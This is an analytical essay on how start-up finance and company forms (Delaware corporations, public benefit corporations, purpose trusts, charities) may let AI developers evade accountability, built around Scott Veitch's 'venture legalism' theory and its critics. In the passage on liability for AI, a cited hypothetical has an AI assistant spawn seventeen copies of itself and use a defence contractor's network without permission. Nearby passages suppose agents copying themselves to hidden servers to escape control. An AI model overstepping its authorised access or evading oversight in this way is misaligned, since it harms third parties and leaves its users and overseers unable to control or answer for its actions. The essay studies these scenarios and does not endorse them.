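# Venture legalism: how start-up investment and legal structures in AI development may evade accountability

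## Start-up finance, company forms and accountability: the background

Venture legalism is the pursuit of risky, high-return technology by lawful means that leave nobody answerable for the harm it causes. The legal scholar Scott Veitch, of the University of Hong Kong, introduced the term in *The Perfect Storm* (2024), an article on artificial intelligence and finance. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he illustrates it with the text, music and images that AI companies copy from the internet to train their models. The companies regard the copying as lawful and rely on it to grow, while the creators say the companies took their work without paying.

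Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Whether the firms that build the most capable AI systems escape accountability, postpone it or merely answer to someone else depends on who funded them, what legal form they take, and who has standing (the right to bring a particular kind of case to court).

### How venture capital works

A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, university endowments, insurance companies and rich individuals, and invests it in young companies that banks consider too risky. The fund is usually a limited partnership. The investors are limited partners and stay passive, while the firm, as general partner, picks the companies, monitors them, and takes an annual fee plus a percentage of the profits. In *Adventure Capital*, a history of the industry from a business law perspective, Pollman (2024)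 says a fund normally lasts ten to twelve years.

Most of a venture fund's profit comes from very few of its companies. One of the earliest venture firms, American Research & Development, made most of its gains over 25 years from a single investment, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty companies. Twelve fail outright, seven return what the fund paid, and one returns sixty times its stake. The fund has turned $200 million into $670 million, and $600 million of that came from one company. A fund manager who expects this pattern has little reason to back a business that will probably double in value. Every company in the portfolio needs some chance of becoming enormous before the fund's term ends.

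Start-ups raise money from investors in rounds labelled by letter. Each round lets investors check a company's progress before committing more, and walk away if it lags. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how large these rounds can become. Nasdaq Private Market's *Anthropic Stock* lists a Series A of $125 million in May 2021 and Series F tranches totalling $13 billion in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company raised $65 billion in one round in late May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion.

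Investors receive preferred shares in return for their money. These shares carry a liquidation preference, which means that if someone buys the company, preferred holders get their money back before the founders and employees, who hold common shares, get anything. Preferred holders can also convert to common shares when that pays better. For example, an investor who paid $10 million for a fifth of a company collects $10 million if the company sells for $15 million. If it sells for $500 million, the investor converts and collects $100 million. The contracts usually also give investors board seats and a veto over major decisions.

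Those board seats have become less dependable as a check. Blanding's *Governing the Wild West of AI* profiles Jennifer Fan, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles who has studied the change. The lead investor in each funding round used to ask for a seat, but much of the money now comes from hedge funds, mutual funds and the investment arms of large technology companies, which often do not ask for one. Fan argues that in AI this leaves decisions to a small group of insiders and reduces the opportunities for accountability. The profile reports her judgement but does not count AI companies' boards, so it is evidence of a concern more than of a measured trend. In an extreme case outside AI, Pollman recounts that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had no board of directors, even though private investors had valued it at $40 billion.

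Investors get paid on exit, when another company buys the start-up or it lists its shares on a stock exchange. Pollman cites an estimate that a start-up is thirty times as likely to be bought as to go public. Through the 1990s, a company that needed very large sums more or less had to list and accept the disclosure rules for public companies. From the early 2000s, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, gradually loosened the rules on private fundraising, so companies could grow very large without listing.

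The system has achieved a lot. Venture capital backs fewer than one in a hundred new American companies, but nearly half of those that reach the stock market. Among public companies founded since 1968, the venture-backed ones account for 92% of research and development spending. Pollman, though critical of the industry, thinks that freedom from close oversight suits businesses that exist to try things that may not work.

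Some leading AI firms are no longer start-ups. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in a public offering in June 2026, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. Anthropic listed in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Venture finance explains how these two companies came to be structured as they are, but they are now also subject to the rules for public companies.

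### Limited liability and directors' duties

A company is a legal person, so it owns property, signs contracts and is sued in its own name. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but, outside rare cases such as fraud, nothing more. Suppose that one of the twelve failed companies in the earlier example of a twenty-company fund did $500 million of damage before it closed. The victims can claim against that company's assets, which may be worth very little. The fund loses the $10 million it invested, as it would have if the company had failed without hurting anyone. If the company had instead been the fund's one great success, the fund would have kept its sixtyfold return. The investor's loss is capped, and the victims bear any damage that the company's assets and insurance don't cover.

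Limited liability is neither unique to AI companies nor improper. Few people would buy shares in a business they do not run if they could lose their house because of a stranger's mistake. The company itself remains liable, as does an executive who personally commits a wrong.

Directors run a company and owe duties of care and loyalty to it and its shareholders. *The Hidden Legal Constraints to Startup and VC Growth* explains that most venture-backed start-ups in the United States incorporate in Delaware because its company law gives founders and investors wide freedom to write their own terms. A Delaware board can consist of one person, and state law does not require independent directors. Courts usually defer to a decision that directors made with proper information and without a conflict of interest. They examine a decision much more closely when directors have a stake on both sides, which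 happens often in start-ups because investors sit on the board.

The best-known case is Trados (2013), which concerned a sale that set the common shareholders against the preferred. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, declared that directors must maximise value for the common shareholders, who are paid last from the proceeds. This review is demanding, but it concerns how one group of investors treats another. Someone injured by the product has no part in it and must sue the company under the ordinary law on negligence, defective products or whatever else fits the harm.

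### Four legal forms and who can enforce them

Some AI developers have adopted legal forms that commit them to purposes beyond making money for shareholders. The table shows who can sue if the people in charge neglect those purposes. It covers only the duties that come with the legal form. Someone with their own injury claim can sue a developer that has any of the four forms.

| Form | What it must serve | Who can enforce that duty |
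|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Charity | Its charitable purpose | The state attorney general; donors in limited cases |
| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Shareholders, the people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a minimum holding |
| Purpose trust (Delaware) | The purpose written into the trust | An enforcer appointed under the trust's terms |

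Shareholders of an ordinary company usually enforce directors' duties through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. A company can restrict these suits, as SpaceX does with a bylaw that allows them only from holders of at least 3% of its stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. At the company's own valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake is worth about $37 billion.

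A charity has no owners to hold it to its purpose, and American courts have mostly refused to let its supporters do so. Two decisions in CALI's casebook *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* show this. In one, Yale University planned to demolish large parts of a divinity school quadrangle that a bequest had helped to build. An heir of the donor, several alumni donors and some current students sued, arguing that people with a special interest should be able to sue when the attorney general does not. The Connecticut court ruled that none of them had the right to sue.

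In the other case, two executors gave $4.2 million from an estate to the Vitae Foundation, an anti-abortion charity, for media campaigns in named markets. They later alleged that nearly half of the money it spent had gone on administration. The Missouri court dismissed their suit without deciding whether that was true. The traditional reason for the rule is that charities would otherwise face a stream of ill-prepared lawsuits. The rule has exceptions. A donor can reserve a right when making the gift, and Missouri now lets the creator of a charitable trust sue, though the court refused to extend this to gifts to charitable corporations. Where no exception applies and the attorney general does nothing, a charity may have nobody else to answer to about its purpose.

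A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with wider duties. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Under the same statute, directors owe those people no duty merely because the company's conduct affects their interests. The board must therefore consider a resident next to a polluting plant or a user harmed by a chatbot, but neither can sue the board for failing to do so.

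Shareholders can sue over the balancing if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At around $95 a share, Anthropic's price on the afternoon of its debut, about 21,000 shares would be enough, a far lower threshold than SpaceX's. Winning is harder, because directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of it. They must also report on the public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders, unless the company's documents require publication.

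A purpose trust holds property for an aim rather than for a person. English law generally recognises one only if the aim is charitable. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* explains that this is because a court needs somebody in whose favour it can order performance. The Attorney General takes that role for charities. Delaware's current statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows a person appointed under the terms of the trust to enforce it. Under the version in the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019), the Court of Chancery appoints someone if that position is vacant. The people who write a Delaware purpose trust can therefore also decide who will enforce it. The form matters in AI because Anthropic has given a trust the power to elect most of its directors.

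### Five routes to accountability

Courts act when somebody brings a case, which is usually after the damage has happened. A judge can award damages, forbid conduct and make the company hand over internal documents. The claimant has to identify a defendant, show that the harm involved a wrong the law recognises, and prove that the wrong caused the harm. Even then, the claimant can collect damages only if the defendant is able to pay.

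An agency with the right powers can demand information, fine a company or stop a product before it hurts anyone, but only within its statute and territory. Pollman observes that start-ups may work in legal grey areas or blind spots until something egregious happens, and that agencies with little money may watch large, established firms first. Veitch, citing Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, adds that corporations cross borders easily, while enforcement falls to many small bodies that each cover one subject in one place. Nemitz's point still applies to AI, but the point about small firms is now somewhat weaker, since no agency could overlook a company worth a trillion dollars.

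Owners and boards can hold a company accountable from the inside. Directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, and shareholders can replace the directors or sue them. No other form of accountability is as quick, but this one serves the public only when the owners' interests match the public's. Investors who can lose only what they put in may want management to take risks that are against the public's interest.

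Charity supervisors, who in the United States are mainly state attorneys general, have a role only where a company's structure includes a charity. This is the case at OpenAI, which began as a charity. Attorneys general have many other duties, and courts don't let most private parties sue over a charity's conduct, so enforcement depends largely on how far the attorneys general choose to pursue a case.

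Public disclosure imposes no penalty by itself, but it supports the other four, because claimants, agencies and shareholders cannot act on conduct they do not know about. Listed companies must publish a great deal, while private ones have to publish very little. Pollman describes two firms that could be virtually identical in value, workforce and reach, although only one is open to public scrutiny. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that it was better for the company to stay private, since public investors might find some of its decisions strange. Even when a company is listed, laws on trade secrets and investigative privilege can keep the public from learning how its systems work if governments buy them for policing or security, another point Veitch takes from Nemitz.

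### What counts as evasion

Critics of AI firms often fail to distinguish four kinds of conduct that call for different responses. One is the lawful use of a legal form. A start-up that incorporates in Delaware for its flexible company law is using the statute as intended and takes nothing from the public. The law of the state of incorporation governs relations among the company, its investors and its managers, but not what the company owes to people injured by its product.

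Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply while its substance stays the same. Pereira found that most Latin American "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least $1 billion, have a parent company abroad, typically in Delaware or the Cayman Islands, often because foreign investors insist on it. The business stays where it was but uses foreign company law. Pereira attributes this to investors' doubts about local law and its enforcement. That is a legitimate motive, and the rules involved mostly protect founders and investors from each other. Arbitrage threatens accountability when a firm uses it to avoid rules that protect outsiders.

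Other firms set out to change the law. The National Venture Capital Association lobbied heavily for the 1979 rule change that let pension funds invest in venture capital, and the industry lobbied again for the 2012 JOBS Act, which eased the rules on private fundraising. When such lobbying succeeds, conduct that the old rule prevented becomes lawful. But a legislature or an agency made that decision, and voters can in principle hold it responsible.

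Breaking the law is distinct from venture legalism. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, went to prison for fraud. Her company is a standard example of what goes wrong in start-ups, but it is a poor example of venture legalism because fraud was already a crime.

Which category an act falls into can depend on an unsettled legal question. If copying books to train a model is lawful, the company has used a freedom that copyright law gives to everyone. If it is unlawful, the company has broken the law, and may have raised billions of dollars on the basis of that breach before any court ruled on it. While the question is open, it is too early to assert or deny evasion with confidence.

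A claim of evasion therefore needs a comparison. It has to identify a foreseeable harm and show that somebody could have made the firm answer for it under a more ordinary arrangement. It then has to show that under the actual arrangement nobody can do so by any of the five routes, or that the consequences are too small to change anything. Fan makes this last point about legal settlements, which some companies may regard as a "cost of doing business". Proof of intention, such as a structure with no commercial reason except to avoid accountability, strengthens the claim, but Veitch's theory does not require it. His larger subject is organised irresponsibility, in which harm is foreseeable and the rules leave no one responsible for it, which can happen without anyone planning it.

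The claim would be weaker if another legal route addressed the harm, as when a regulator acts where no individual could sue. It would also be weaker if the arrangement required the firm to give up something substantial, such as control that its founders wanted to keep, or if the law lacked specific rules only because the technology is new. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that hasty technology laws protect established firms, discourage experiment and replace older legal principles with brittle special rules. Readers who do not share his dislike of new legislation can still accept part of this argument, since the absence of an AI statute proves little until someone shows that the general law of negligence, fraud or copyright has also failed.

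Delayed accountability is the hardest case to classify. FTX's lack of a board did not protect its founder, and prosecutors and regulators acted quickly once customers had tried to withdraw their money and the exchange had collapsed. But accountability had failed inside the company, and it came from outside too late to prevent the loss. Delay could matter even more in a slower case, because a fund that sells its shares in year eight generally keeps the proceeds, whatever a court orders the company to pay in year twelve.

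## The legal theory: Scott Veitch's argument and objections to it

Veitch's theory contains a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that companies and investors can use lawful structures, such as contracts and corporations, to keep the profits of a risky technology while nobody has to answer for the harm. The strong claim is that AI is acquiring a kind of power that no court, legislature or police force can hold to account, whatever laws exist. The two claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept the modest one while rejecting the strong one.

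According to the abstract of *The Perfect Storm*, capitalism and digital power combine to produce "novel and dangerous styles of organised irresponsibility" that conventional legal mechanisms cannot reach. In it, Veitch refers to AI in financial technology and draws on the Soviet jurist Evgeny Pashukanis, the French theorist Jean Baudrillard and the French legal scholar Alain Supiot. The 2025 paper *Algorithmic A-Legality* sets out how ordinary investment leads, step by step, to a power outside the law.

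### The bet and who carries it

A venture fund can afford many failures because one success pays for them. Veitch applies this pattern to the law. Companies quickly invest large sums in a new technology, working within the rules or in the gaps between them, because the winners will earn very large returns. Part of the gamble is legal, since a court or legislature may object later. The comparison fails on one point, because much of the loss from an untested technology can fall on people who never agreed to the bet.

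Veitch thinks that investors in AI are also betting against human labour. He compares them to short sellers, traders who profit when a price falls, because much of their expected return comes from needing fewer or cheaper workers. Taken alone, this is a point about inequality, because a firm that replaces clerks with software has not escaped accountability unless it has evaded an obligation to them. Veitch connects the bet to accountability by predicting what would follow a collapse. He argues that after the financial crash of 2008, the relatively few people who had caused the damage escaped responsibility, and taxpayers paid for the rescue. He expects the same to happen once societies depend on AI so heavily that no government dares let it fail.

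### Law as a source of impunity

Veitch's earlier book, *Law and Irresponsibility* (2007), examines how legal institutions deflect responsibility for large-scale harms, including colonialism and nuclear devastation. Veitch argues that this irresponsibility is organised because responsibility disperses in consistent patterns, which he traces to legal forms and the social and political conditions behind them. Most proposals for governing AI take the opposite approach, treating law as the remedy and calling on legislators to fill the gaps in it.

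A hypothetical example shows how this pattern could arise in AI. A bank screens loan applicants with a model licensed from a developer, and the model scores people from one district unfairly. The bank relied on the developer's tests. The developer's contract requires the bank to check the model on its own customers. The data supplier promised nothing about how others would use the data. Every contract is valid, and each firm did roughly what its role required. A rejected applicant may find that the harm is obvious but that each firm can blame another. Discrimination law might still make the bank liable, and anyone who alleges organised irresponsibility has to check whether it does.

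Veitch cites Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist and defender of the rule of law, to show that lawful power can still be unaccountable. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek warned that officials can have full legal authority without being under legal control. A statute may specify exactly how they must act, but one that lets them act as they please can "legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". Veitch's own example is the English rule that, until the 1990s, gave a husband legal immunity for raping his wife. Wives had no recourse, even though few people doubted that England was a rule-of-law society.

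Contracts can have a similar effect in private life. A review of Katharina Pistor's *The Law of Capitalism and How to Transform It* (2025) in the European Review of Books opens with the terms and conditions on a new phone. Nobody reads them, and users can't change them or use the phone without accepting them, but the law treats tapping "Agree" as free consent. If those terms let a provider close accounts for any reason, a closure can be both arbitrary and lawful.

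Hayek's argument supports the modest thesis well but gives no support to the strong one. He was contrasting two kinds of law, and the kind that prescribes in advance how the powerful must act does restrain them. He was also writing about the state. Private firms face other limits, such as competition and injury claims, although these are weak where a firm has few rivals and the harm is hard to trace.

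Veitch also cites the European Union's AI Act, which excludes military, defence and national security uses, whether the developer is a public body or a company. He takes this as open evidence that lawmakers put some harms beyond the reach of the law. The example is weaker than it looks, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the exclusion partly reflects a limit on the Union's powers. An exemption from the Act also does not remove obligations under national law or the laws of war. Still, the exclusion means that a company can build a system for an army without meeting duties that would apply if it sold the same system to a hospital.

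An essay in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that critics who accuse technology companies of lawlessness overlook the law's role in the industry, which lets companies credibly reply that they comply with the law. But if the law permits the harm, compliance doesn't show that a company is accountable for it.

### From legal to a-legal

Technology companies often move before regulators do. Veitch cites two scholars who have described this in finance. Pistor has written about the advantages of moving first, and Veitch takes the phrase "invest first, get approval later" from Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its technology companies. For example, a payments company might launch a service that no existing licence covers, sign up millions of customers, and apply for a licence once closing the service would cause an outcry. The regulator acts late and under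 pressure, but it eventually grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Regulatory entrepreneurship, in which changing the law is part of the business plan, also aims to obtain a rule.

Veitch thinks this technique is centuries old and that AI breaks with it. His own formula is "legal first, a-legal later". The company starts out lawfully, or at least arguably, and what it builds then moves beyond what a regulator could approve or forbid.

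Veitch's idea resembles what policy scholars call the pacing problem. According to *The source of unexplored opportunities or an unpredictable risk factor?*, people can steer a new technology while its effects are still unpredictable, but once the effects are clear the technology is too embedded to change. In Veitch's sequence, nobody intervenes early partly because lawmakers and courts are then authorising the technology. The sequence also implies that refusing authorisation early might have worked, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the law is powerless.

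Veitch argues for the final step by distinguishing the company that trains a model from the model itself. The company is a legal person, so a court can ask whether it acted lawfully, for example when it copied text and images for training. The trained model, and the agents that people build on it, reason and act in ways that no programmer wrote. An agent is not a legal person, has no intention in the legal sense, and is not motivated by the threat of punishment, yet it influences what people do. Veitch concludes that people are now subject to a power that judges can call neither legal nor illegal. He says that applying legal norms to it is a category mistake, like reading a criminal statute to a horse.

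Decentralised AI fits this description best. Its agents run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central operator. Veitch cites Hu and colleagues (2025), who attribute "machine sovereignty" to such agents because they can operate on their own and move money and computing resources themselves. The same technology can hide their operations from governments and the public.

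The word "a-legality" comes from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, whose *Boundaries, Limits, Fault Lines* describes a legal order as a form of joint action in which authorities uphold who ought to do what, where and when. An illegal act breaks one of those rules, while an a-legal act challenges the whole way those rules are drawn. Suppose a mining company owns a mountain, and a community that holds it sacred blocks the road. A judge can rule that the protesters are trespassing or that they own the land. Both rulings treat the mountain as property, so neither addresses the protesters' claim that nobody can own it.

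Some a-legal acts reveal only a limit, a way of ordering things that the community has excluded but could still adopt. For example, a legislature could take the mountain out of the property system. Other a-legal acts reveal a fault line, which the legal order could not cross. Michaels (2019), in *A Symmetry of Asymmetries?*, explains Lindahl's theory through a similar contrast between what a legal order does not currently regulate and what it could not regulate at all.

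Veitch's strong thesis requires AI to be on a fault line, and Lindahl's concept of a-legality is poorly suited to showing that it is. In the passage that Veitch quotes, an act is a-legal because it carries a normative claim (a claim about how things ought to be) that existing law cannot accommodate. The protesters on the mountain make such a claim, but an AI agent that overcharges people for insurance does not. Loughlin (2014), in *A-legality or jus politicum?*, objects that Lindahl's essential point shows what is special about politics and does not extend to the many normative orders in society. If Loughlin is right, applying the concept to software takes it even further from the cases it fits.

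Veitch offered a partial answer in *The Inhuman in the Human*, a discussion published by Critical Legal Thinking in 2024. He calls an activity normative if it follows a standard, rule or aim, whether or not anyone has stated it. An algorithm that pursues a target qualifies, but so do many other things. In the same discussion, Daniel Matthews, a legal scholar at the University of Warwick, says that a virus has norms of its own, and that people nevertheless made the coronavirus an object of regulation. Governments regulated travel, gatherings and workplaces rather than expecting the virus to obey. If AI agents are normative only in this wide sense, legislators can deal with them in the same way, through the people and companies around them.

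### Why Veitch rejects democratic and authoritarian control

Veitch's main opponent on democracy is Jamie Susskind, whose book *The Digital Republic* (2023) also identifies unaccountable power as the central problem. Susskind wants laws that make powerful technologies reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live under them. Veitch replies that societies with deep economic, racial and gender divisions have no single set of such values, and that democratic constitutions separate political equality from economic power. Citing the economic historian Karl Polanyi, he argues that the American Constitution protected private property so strongly that voters were powerless against owners. He concludes that "if democracy is the answer, you've asked the wrong question", because democracies that fail to restrain economic power are working as designed.

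Veitch also compares law to computer code. He argues that some legal rules are not open to argument, in reply to lawyers who usually distinguish law from code because people can argue over what a legal rule means. A supreme court cannot question its own power to decide cases without undermining itself, and anyone who goes to court must restate their complaint in legal terms. This fairly describes a legal system's foundations, but the rules on who pays when an AI system injures someone are not among them, and legislatures regularly change such rules.

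Governments' reliance on AI suppliers is more troubling. In 2021 a senior executive of Palantir, which sells data systems to public bodies, said the company aimed to become the American government's "central operating system". A government that cannot run its tax or health services without a supplier has a strong reason not to punish it. This dependence explains weak enforcement, but the government still has the legal power to enforce and can become less dependent by keeping alternative suppliers.

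In this part of the argument, Veitch judges democracy by whether it reverses inequality. Accountability requires less than that, because voters who tolerate enormous fortunes can still elect a legislature that makes companies pay for the injuries their products cause.

Veitch thinks that AI will make authoritarian governments less secure, even though they watch their citizens closely and face little supervision by courts or the press. The technology crosses borders, and hostile agents can attack from a distance. A regime cannot frighten an agent with threats or prison as it can a dissident, and the agent may be able to copy itself elsewhere. An agent can imitate loyalty to the nation or the party but cannot feel it. Regimes that base their legitimacy on economic growth are also exposed to global booms and busts, while automation makes more of their citizens redundant and disaffected.

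Most of this concerns whether regimes survive. The part about punishment is the most relevant to accountability, but there Veitch considers the agents and not the people who run them. A state cannot jail a program, but it can jail the operator or cut the power to the data centre. Those measures fail when the operator is abroad or unknown, but states have long had the same problem with smugglers and foreign hackers.

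### Whether an AI's autonomy frees the company behind it

No published reply to Veitch's two papers seems to have appeared, so the strongest objections come from lawyers who work on liability for AI. One objection starts from his comparison with a horse. Courts do not expect horses to understand statutes, but they have long made owners and keepers pay for much of the damage that animals do. An animal's lack of legal personality never protected its owner from liability. A court can likewise hold people liable for an AI agent they chose to build or use. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, analyse autonomous systems with legal concepts of this kind, including delegated agency, harm and liability.

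California has put the principle into a statute, AB 316. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and removes a defence that some AI developers had tried to use. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer answer a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The text, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

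Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide in a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters argued that injured people would have no recourse if courts accepted the defence, and wrote that even the bill's opponents agreed with the rule. The bill's operative part is a single sentence, and California could pass it without abolishing property or corporations.

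But AB 316 only stops developers from blaming the AI. It does not create a new right to compensation, and claimants still have to prove their case. A developer can instead argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, and that argument becomes more plausible as systems become more autonomous. Veitch's worry that autonomous AI strains legal concepts such as causation therefore remains, in a weaker form, because the unpredictability of a company's product can defeat a claim even though the law applies to the company.

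Even a successful claimant may not get paid. According to the abstract of *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), if AI evolves in ways its designers did not intend, the firms involved may be judgment-proof, meaning their assets are too small to cover the harm.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start from a more basic difficulty. Before a court can decide who is liable, somebody has to establish which AI acted and on whose behalf. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. Three months later FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. No one admits to running the program that authorised the connection, and some of the other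 programs no longer exist.

Courts could apply ordinary liability rules if an AI's actions were connected to a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They think this will not be enough, for reasons close to Veitch's. The human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful user cannot predict or supervise every decision an agent makes. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker and, in some cases, the employer. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish an AI agent too, so it must also be able to tell one agent from another, which they call thick identity.

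Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

1. The owner enters the A-corp in a public register and gives a managing AI a secret digital key.
2. The managing AI issues narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to inspect network settings without changing them, or to spend up to $100.
3. Each action carries a digital signature, so an investigator can trace it to the A-corp and its owner.
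4. The A-corp holds property in its own name, and a victim can sue it.
5. If it loses, it has less money for the computing power that its AI systems need to pursue any goal at all.

The last step directly challenges Veitch's claim that sanctions cannot influence an algorithm. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI able to work around obstacles to a goal will also change course when a penalty would put the goal further away. They do not assume that the AI feels fear or cares about money. They expect badly run A-corps to lose their assets and shut down, leaving the better-run ones. An AI that copied itself to a hidden server would still need computing power, and it would struggle to buy any without an A-corp.

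This is a proposal, and its central prediction needs more testing. Finding another route when a piece of software is missing doesn't show that an agent would behave well today because of a lawsuit it might face next year. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but the penalties are simulated and the models have no property of their own at stake. Driving bad A-corps out of business would also offer little protection against a harm so large that it must not happen even once.

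Veitch rejects legal personality for AI agents because it would treat them as human, a status they cannot bear. But a corporation also lacks feelings and a conscience, and suing it is still useful because it owns property. Arbel and colleagues give legal personality to the company rather than the software, so most of Veitch's objection does not apply to their scheme.

His modest thesis, however, applies rather well to the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues would normally give an A-corp's owners limited liability. If the A-corp could not cover the damage it did, victims could collect the rest from its owners only on some other legal ground. A court can make owners pay if they gave the company too little capital or used it to hide fraud, and people who order a harmful act or negligently build a harmful system remain liable themselves. Arbel and colleagues would also accept unlimited liability if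 experience showed the need for it. Still, they offer limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, so the legal form that would make AI agents traceable would also cap what its owners pay.

Other cited scholars would go less far or take a different approach. Jack Balkin thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Lynn LoPucki has argued that algorithms should be banned from running businesses because the arrangement would mainly be useful for crime.

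An agent with its own money, no known owner and a host that does not check its customers could escape all of these remedies. Arbel and colleagues concede that people who prefer secrecy will not check an agent's credentials voluntarily, and they would make such checks compulsory. Even without a known owner, a judge could rule that whoever released the agent had acted unlawfully, and could order an exchange to return stolen money. The victim would still have no identifiable defendant, as after a hit-and-run, but that is a failure of enforcement and does not show that legal categories do not apply. The leading AI companies are in a very different position, since they have offices, bank accounts and named directors.

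### "Does not" and "cannot"

Veitch anticipates the objection to his pessimism that English law eventually changed to protect wives, so it could presumably change to protect people from AI. He replies that this may be possible, but only by giving up the elements of modern law that sustain capitalism, including property, rights and individual legal personality.

That reply requires too much. Capitalist countries have introduced strict liability for defective products, workplace safety rules and compulsory motor insurance without abolishing property. Veitch could fairly say that none of these ended inequality, but they made particular firms and people answer for particular harms. The question here is whether anyone can do the same for AI.

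Veitch gave a broader account of law a year earlier. In the discussion that Critical Legal Thinking published in 2024, he said that legal techniques can support, block, enhance or hide other forces in society, and that legal forms can both empower and disempower. If legal techniques can sometimes block a force such as capital, law is not powerless in general. Veitch would need a separate argument that AI is the exception. The one he gives, from autonomy, does not apply to the companies that build and use AI.

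The historical record that Veitch assembles is still good evidence about what will probably happen. If legal systems have repeatedly protected powerful actors from the consequences of large-scale harm, it is reasonable to expect them to do so again, and to be suspicious when companies endorse a reform. But the record cannot show that a different outcome is impossible.

The difference between "does not" and "cannot" also matters in practice. Better statutes and better-funded regulators are worth fighting for if existing law merely fails to hold AI companies to account, but that effort is wasted if law cannot do so. Veitch calls for a transformation of thought but proposes no institution to replace courts and legislatures. The strong thesis also undercuts the accusation of evasion, because companies would have little reason to use legal forms to avoid accountability that no law could impose.

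### What could refute the theory

Veitch's strong thesis is hard to test because of how he phrases it. He writes that AI's power "starts to selectively exceed" what the law can control, and that states will be powerless "in the medium to long term". If a court ordered a company to pay for something its agent did, he could place the case in the earlier stage of venture legalism, where judges can still tell legal from illegal, and reserve a-legality for harms that no court has reached yet. If the court dismissed the claim instead, he could count that as support.

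A fair test of the strong thesis would specify in advance that the defendant is identifiable and within the court's territory, and that an adequate statute is in force. If courts under those conditions regularly made companies pay for unforeseen acts by autonomous agents, and the sums were large enough to change how companies behaved, that would seriously weaken the thesis. It would also weaken the thesis if a regulator ordered the withdrawal of a widely used agent and the agent stayed withdrawn. A failure would support the thesis only if the court or regulator could find no legal category for what had happened, because many cases fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of money, evidence or political will.

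The modest thesis is easier to check because it can be tested one company and one harm at a time. It fails for a given company if a legal rule covers the people it injures and they have a defendant who can pay. But the thesis is too easy to confirm, since limited liability leaves some victims unpaid in every industry. To show that AI is distinctive, its defenders would have to find that AI companies pay for a smaller share of the harm they cause than other risky businesses do.

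## Models from company law and economics

Veitch's modest thesis is about what companies can do and leaves open when they would have an incentive to do it. Legal scholars and economists have studied that question for decades. Their models show when a company gains by moving faster than the law, when it saves money by skipping a worthwhile precaution, and when its investors would prefer the more dangerous of two plans. A company can respond to all of these incentives without anyone in it intending harm.

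### Building a business on a change in the law

Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, describe companies that make changing the law a major part of their strategy from the start. Most corporate lobbying is defensive. American carmakers, for example, have long fought fuel-efficiency rules that would raise their costs, but they did not start out planning to repeal a law against making cars. Uber, by contrast, launched a smartphone taxi service in cities that regulated taxis heavily, when many observers would have called its legality questionable at best.

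The change can be a new statute or a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the old one, which is worth just as much to the company. The term also applies to a single line of business within a firm. Google's search engine was plainly legal when the company began developing self-driving cars, which could succeed only if states allowed them on their roads.

Companies of this kind often start operating without asking permission. They read unclear laws in their own favour, or argue that legislators could not have foreseen such a new business. Uber reportedly ignored regulators' order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city, and it paid its drivers' fines in Paris. The investor Marc Andreessen recounted a lawyer's advice that bitcoin could be a currency, a commodity and a security at once. By this account, regulators would fight over who was in charge of it, and the venture capitalist's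 job was "to sneak through the fight".

The company then tries to become "too big to ban". Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. Such low fares make more sense if passengers are also voters who will complain when politicians try to ban the service.

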